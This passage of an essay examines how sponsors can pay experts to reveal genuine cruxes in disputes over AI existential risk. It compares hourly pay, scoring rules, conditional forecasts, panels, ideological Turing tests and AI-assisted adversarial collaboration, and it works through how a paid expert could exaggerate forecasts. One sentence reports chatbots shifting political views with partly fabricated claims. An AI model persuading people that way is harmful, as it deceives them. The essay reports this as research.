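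They can also point out that AI has become far more capable without causing a catastrophe. But this doesn't count heavily against the concerned group, because most of them expected the danger to come when AI could outmatch people at nearly everything. The absence of warning signs is better evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if METR's testers still hadn't found the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030.

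The concerned group could object that the fourfold figure comes from people who were wrong about AI progress. That is a fair reason to trust it less, but four closely related results are too little evidence to justify ignoring it. A skeptic at 0.12% who applied the full fourfold increase would still be at only about 0.5%, while the median concerned participant was at 20%.

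## Which payments reveal a real crux

FRI paid participants in its 2023 project by the hour, so nobody earned more by naming a crux that scored well. Another sponsor might prefer to pay for results. Suppose one of that sponsor's experts, Maya, will say whatever earns her the most money. Most experts also care about the truth and their reputations, but a payment can't reveal much about their real cruxes if lying about them earns the most.

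If the sponsor pays by the hour, Maya has no reason to lie about her beliefs, but she also has no reason to search hard for a crux, and she has an incentive to work slowly.

If the sponsor pays Maya $10 for each percentage point her credence changes, she can collect $200 without changing her mind by claiming to start at 40% and then reporting her true credence of 20%. The sponsor could ask for starting credences before announcing the payment, but this works only once with the same people, and Maya could still make up her final credence.

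Paying Maya to persuade other people gives her a reason to say whatever works, true or not. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large studies in which chatbots changed people's political views by giving them many factual claims, some of them fabricated. A human expert paid to persuade would have the same temptation, though concern for their reputation might restrain them.

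A proper scoring rule rewards Maya for honest forecasts of events that resolve soon. But it pays her the same for a good forecast about an irrelevant event as for one about an event that would greatly change her view of AI. The sponsor therefore learns what she expects to happen but not which events are her cruxes.

### How to fake a crux

The sponsor could instead pay for the crux itself. Suppose it offers $1,000 times the crux's percent of maximum, which is its value of information (VOI) as a share of the highest VOI any question could have. Maya thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and that a certain event has a 35% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happened, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%.

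| What Maya reports | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Percent of maximum | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% | $21 |
| An exaggerated reaction | 35% | 50% | 3.85% | 30% | $303 |
| A false chance and an exaggerated reaction | 20% | 99% | 0.25% | 95% | $950 |

Maya can multiply her payment by more than 14 just by saying that the event would raise her forecast to 50%. She also has to lower her other conditional forecast to 3.85% so that the two still average to 20%, but this is easy to work out and increases her score further.

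Checking that the numbers are consistent wouldn't catch Maya, because all three of her answers would pass both of the checks Rosenberg and colleagues ran. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, six because the probabilities contradicted one another and seven because the probabilities implied that the person would be completely certain about the catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

The sponsor could also pay her for an accurate forecast of the event, but this would barely discourage the biggest lie. If it paid $100 × (1 − Brier score), reporting 20% instead of 35% would cost her $2.25 on average, while the lie earns her $929 more than the truth.

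Even waiting until 2100 would reveal very little about whether 28% or 50% was the better forecast. If the event happens but there has been no catastrophe by then, that outcome was only 1.44 times as likely under 28% as under 50% (0.72 ÷ 0.50). The sponsor would need the results of many similar forecasts to tell honest experts from exaggerators, which isn't possible for human extinction because it can happen only once.

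People may also want to hide their cruxes. An expert who has publicly called the event meaningless might report the same 20% forecast for both cases, whether it happens or not, so the question would score zero.

### Paying for conditional forecasts

A sponsor can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs and the outcome it forecasts becomes known. If Maya says the risk would be 50% after some event, and the event never happens, the sponsor can't tell whether she was right. In a conditional prediction market, traders get their money back when the condition fails. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites these refunds as one reason such markets have developed slowly.

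Refunds needn't make people dishonest. If a proper scoring rule pays Maya only if the condition occurs, she does best by reporting what she believes would happen in that case. But she has less reason to think carefully about unlikely conditions. A $100 payment that depends on an event with a 1% chance is worth at most $1 to her on average, so a sponsor interested in red flags would have to offer far larger payments to get her to think carefully about them.

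A different problem arises when the forecasts affect whether the condition occurs. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies using markets in which traders forecast what would happen under each one. Suppose a funder will back whichever of two projects has the higher market forecast of success. The forecast is 50% for project A and 40% for project B, but Maya knows that A's real chance is 10%. If she says so, the funder will choose B, cancel the forecasts about A, and pay her nothing for the correction. If she lowers A only to 41%, the funder will choose A, the worse project, and she can expect to earn something for moving the forecast in the right direction.

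The computer scientist Yiling Chen and her colleagues showed in 2011 how to remove this incentive. The funder must give every option some chance of being chosen and pay more for forecasts about the unlikely choices. If A still has a 5% chance of selection, the funder multiplies the payment for forecasts about A by 20, so on average Maya earns as much for correcting A as she would if the funder were certain to choose it. But the funder must sometimes back a project it believes is worse. A funder might accept this for small grants, but a government is unlikely to choose an AI policy this way.

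Short-run questions can be resolved without waiting until 2100. *Metaculus launches Conditional Cup* announced a tournament with a new pair of conditional questions every week. Both questions in a pair can be about the same outcome, one assuming that some event happens and the other assuming that it doesn't.

A sponsor could use a chain of such questions to test a claimed crux. Suppose Maya says that an event in 2030 would raise the risk of catastrophe to 50%. She should then probably expect some lesser disasters soon after the event. Suppose she thinks there would be a 12% chance of a deadly AI accident by 2032 if the event happened, but reports 40% to make her story more convincing. Under a $100 Brier payment, she would lose an average of $7.84 if the event happened. The event has a 35% chance of happening, so her expected loss from lying is about $2.74. The accuracy payment would have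 to be about $10,300 to cancel the $283 she gains by exaggerating the crux.

She might also avoid the test by saying that the danger will begin only after 2032. Some people sincerely believe this, so the sponsor can't treat it as proof that she is lying. Conditional trees can link nearer events to later ones, but nobody can score the last outcome in the chain in time.

AI forecasters could make long chains easier to examine. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 branches, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year before his article. The experts he interviewed thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

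FRI is also using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, to test whether forecasters can tell what an event causes. Researchers can load an old saved game, change one decision and replay it many times. The range of outcomes gives them a right answer to compare forecasts with, which they can't get for a real election or AI policy. A forecaster who does well in the game might still do badly in the real world.

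### Writing down what would change your mind

An expert could write down their conditional forecasts before a crux resolves. The sponsor would ask for a new credence afterwards and compare the two. FRI kept 634 sets of forecasts from the 2023 project, most of them on questions that resolve by 2030.

The comparison would help measure whether sincere people know what would change their minds. There is some reason to doubt that they do, given the concerned participants' unexpected reaction to political attention and the tests that Kahneman and Anne Treisman explained away.

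But the comparison can't show whether Maya is misreporting her beliefs. She can say that an event would take her to 50%, wait for it to happen, and report 50% again. Paying her to report the number she committed to would make this worse, because an honest expert who had since learned something reassuring would lose money by reporting it. The sponsor should therefore publish the comparison without attaching a bonus to it.

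Experts may also refuse to make commitments. Tetlock once proposed such an arrangement to the psychologists behind the implicit association test, a timed sorting task that researchers use to look for unconscious bias. Both sides would state their probabilities, say how specified evidence would change them, and then run the experiments. The negotiations reportedly broke down.

A commitment to act would be harder to fake. A grantmaker who says that a test result would double its estimate of AI risk could promise to move $10 million if that result came in. The promise would show that the result mattered to its decisions. However, a superforecaster with no budget can't make a comparable promise, and people sometimes have good reasons to change their estimates without changing what they do.

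### Asking what a panel will think later

A sponsor could instead pay Maya to predict what a panel will believe after the crux resolves. Suppose a panel of AI safety researchers now puts the risk at 20%, and Maya expects their median to rise to 29% if the event happens. The sponsor promises to survey them again in 2031 and pay her $100 minus 10 cents times the square of her error in percentage points. If she predicts 50% to support her exaggerated crux, and the panel then says 29%, she loses $44.10. This gives her a reason to be honest without anyone having to wait until 2100.

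But it only gives her a reason to be honest about the panel, not about herself. She could correctly predict 29% for the panel and say that she would go to 50% because she understands the event better. The sponsor would learn that either Maya or the panel had an unusual view, but not which one.

Reciprocal scoring encouraged effort in Karger and colleagues' 2021 experiment, but the panel's questions had answers that would soon be known. There is no comparable evidence for a panel that will judge the risk of extinction several years later.

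FRI found that questions about other people's later views could score well. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds beat each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the simulated samples that FRI drew to test its rankings. But Rosenberg and colleagues dropped four sets of forecasts from that question, more than from any other. Some participants may have found it hard to imagine both a future event and how other people would interpret it.

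The panel can also be wrong. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months. An expert who had foreseen this would have earned more by predicting the panel's mistake than by sharing the panel's view, and the sponsor might have mistaken the panel's stubbornness for evidence that the event didn't matter.

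### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Someone writes as if they held the opposing view, and people who hold that view try to tell the impostor from those who share it.

For example, a sponsor could mix ten essays by skeptics about AI with ten by concerned researchers pretending to be skeptics. Skeptical judges would label each essay real or fake and earn a small payment for every correct label. If they labeled 80% of the real essays and 75% of the fake ones as real, the impostors would have shown they could state the skeptics' case almost as well as real skeptics. Paying the judges for accuracy gives them a reason not to reject good impostors out of spite.

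Passing would show that a writer knew how the other side talks, but it wouldn't show what would change anyone's mind. The skeptics and concerned participants in FRI's project listed most of each other's arguments and still disagreed. Writing the essay could also change the writer's view, as defending an assigned side often did in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. A sponsor that also wants to know what the writer originally believed should measure credences before the exercise.

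A version about cruxes might be more useful. Each impostor could predict a typical opponent's conditional forecasts and earn more for getting closer to the opponents' actual answers. A skeptic might know every argument about AI copying itself but wrongly expect the concerned group to become much more worried if testers found that AI could do it. The forecasts would reveal this misunderstanding, while an essay might not. Opponents would still need to answer honestly, and the sponsor shouldn't pay them for making their cruxes look important.

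An outside arbiter could look for dishonest answers by questioning both sides. If Maya says that an event would raise her forecast from 20% to 50%, the arbiter might ask which of her other forecasts would change and why she considered the event less important a month earlier. This might expose a careless lie, but a well-prepared expert could answer every question without believing her own answers, because the arbiter can judge only whether her reasons sound plausible.

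Some evidence suggests that opposing arguments help outsiders judge facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman (2025) reports that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side, with an advantage of 4% to 10%. But researchers could check those judgments against known answers, and an arbiter has no known answer for what would really change Maya's mind.

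An AI arbiter would be cheaper but might not be neutral. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) points out that existing tests of AI judges tend to reward agreement with the majority and overlook minority views. A judge that did well on such tests might rate an unusual crux as implausible just because few people share it.

### Using the other person's probability

FRI has explored "counterpart credences", which measure how much one side would update if the other side's probability for a crux were correct. In FRI's example about METR's tests, Blake, the skeptic, gave testers a 15% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, while Yael, the concerned participant, gave them 31.5%.

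If Yael accepted Blake's probabilities for the test result, Yael's expected forecast of catastrophe would fall slightly, from 22.9% to 21.1% (0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4%). If Blake accepted Yael's probabilities, Blake's expected forecast would rise only from 0.200% to 0.204%. Most of their disagreement would remain in either case.

The measure can also change which questions look important. FRI's detailed question about two deadly AI incidents ranked 17th in value for the concerned group when FRI used that group's own probabilities, but 27th when FRI calculated how much the skeptics would expect the concerned group to learn.

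But using counterpart credences doesn't stop anyone from exaggerating. Suppose Maya's opponent gives her crux a 10% chance. If the opponent were right, her average credence in catastrophe would fall from 20% to about 16.9% on her honest forecasts, but to about 8.5% on her exaggerated ones. A sponsor that paid for the larger fall would be paying her to pretend that the opponent could easily persuade her.

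### AI as an assistant in designing tests

When a dispute is about something researchers can measure, they can test a proposed crux instead of trusting anyone's account of it. The hard part is finding a test that both sides accept. Most of the researchers Isch and colleagues surveyed thought adversarial collaborations were harder than their usual projects, partly because they spent so long discussing methods.

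Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models (LLMs) to help with this step in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). The dispute was about how people estimate the number of minority faces in a crowd. The psychologist Rasha Kardosh and her colleagues had reported that people overestimate the number, and more so when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own society.

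Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, accepted the first finding but not the second. People also overestimate the number of blue marbles among mostly red ones, so rarity alone can produce the effect. They objected that the second rested on a single experiment, in which White Americans judged displays of African American and White faces. With only White American observers, the experiment can't easily separate the effect of being a minority in society from other differences between the two sets of faces.

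The LLMs extracted and organized the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested initial designs for experiments. The researchers then refined these into two preregistered experiments. They varied both which ethnic group was the minority in the display and which was the minority in the participants' communities, to separate the two effects.

Participants overestimated minorities in the displays, and more so when the same group was a minority where they lived, which supported Kardosh's side. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results, and all four of the original critics signed the joint paper. The critics therefore accepted a process in which AI had helped frame the dispute, though only after people had revised the AI's designs.

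Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this AI-assisted collaboration with one that had no AI, so the researchers might have reached the same designs and results with a good human arbiter. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can make the process seem fairer by serving as an impartial observer, but we can't tell from one successful collaboration how often rivals would accept an AI in that role, especially if it kept favouring one side.

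Other results suggest that people should keep control of the design. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that LLMs had derived from the scientists' own papers. None of the models proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction of no effect, without being prompted. In a dispute like the one over minority faces, one side's position may be that an effect doesn't exist. An AI that works from both sides' published claims is less likely to miss that position than one that comes up with the hypotheses itself.

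AI help doesn't always improve the work either. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers, randomly assigned to 103 teams, tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Checking a rival's analysis in an adversarial collaboration is a similar job, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

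*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further by assigning an AI agent to represent each theory. The system also writes models and chooses the experiments that should best distinguish them. Its developers tried it in a simulation with three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. No human theorist had to accept an unwelcome result, which Kahneman found the hardest part of the process, so the study couldn't test that part.

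### Comparing the designs

The table separates evidence that a design works from reasons to expect it to work. Experiments on ordinary survey respondents or chatbots are only indirect evidence about experts with careers at stake.

| What the sponsor pays for or requests | What it can isolate | Main way to game or misread it | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of engagement | Exposure to the other side | Working slowly or paying little attention | Experiments on exposure; reasoning about experts |
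| Reported movement | Little, unless the starting credence is reliable | Inventing either credence | Reasoning |
| Persuading others | Whether an argument moves its audience | Rhetoric and false facts | Experiments with chatbots; reasoning about paid experts |
| Accuracy on short-run questions | Honest beliefs about those questions | Ignoring which questions matter to the dispute | Mathematical proof and forecasting experiments |
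| A crux with high VOI | Little, if the score determines the pay | Exaggerating conditional forecasts | Worked calculation |
| An advance commitment | Whether people predict their own updates well | Repeating the original lie | Reasoning and a few individual cases |
| Forecasts of a later panel | What an expert thinks would move that panel | Predicting its biases | Experiments with panels that answer immediately; reasoning about later ones |
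| An ideological Turing test | Ability to state the other side's case | Imitating it without understanding its cruxes | Reasoning |
| An outside arbiter | Whether an expert's explanation is plausible | Preparing a convincing story | Experiments on judging facts; reasoning about cruxes |
| Counterpart credences | How much the dispute depends on the crux's probability | Exaggerating conditional forecasts | Calculation from FRI's forecasts |
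| A jointly designed test | Which claim the agreed evidence supports | Choosing a test that threatens neither theory | Case studies, without comparison groups |

A sponsor could pay people by the hour to search for cruxes, add prizes for accuracy on the short-run questions they find, and publish their conditional forecasts for later comparison. Since the sponsor wouldn't pay for high-scoring cruxes, searchers would have no financial reason to exaggerate them. Forecasters would have some reason to estimate a crux's probability carefully. Participants might still fail to predict what would change their minds.

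Researchers could easily test how much people exaggerate when VOI determines their pay. They could give two random groups of experts the same list of possible cruxes, then pay one group a flat fee and the other according to its VOI scores. Using the same list would stop one group from scoring higher just by searching harder for good questions. If the second group's median score were several times as high, that would be good evidence that the payment had changed what people reported.
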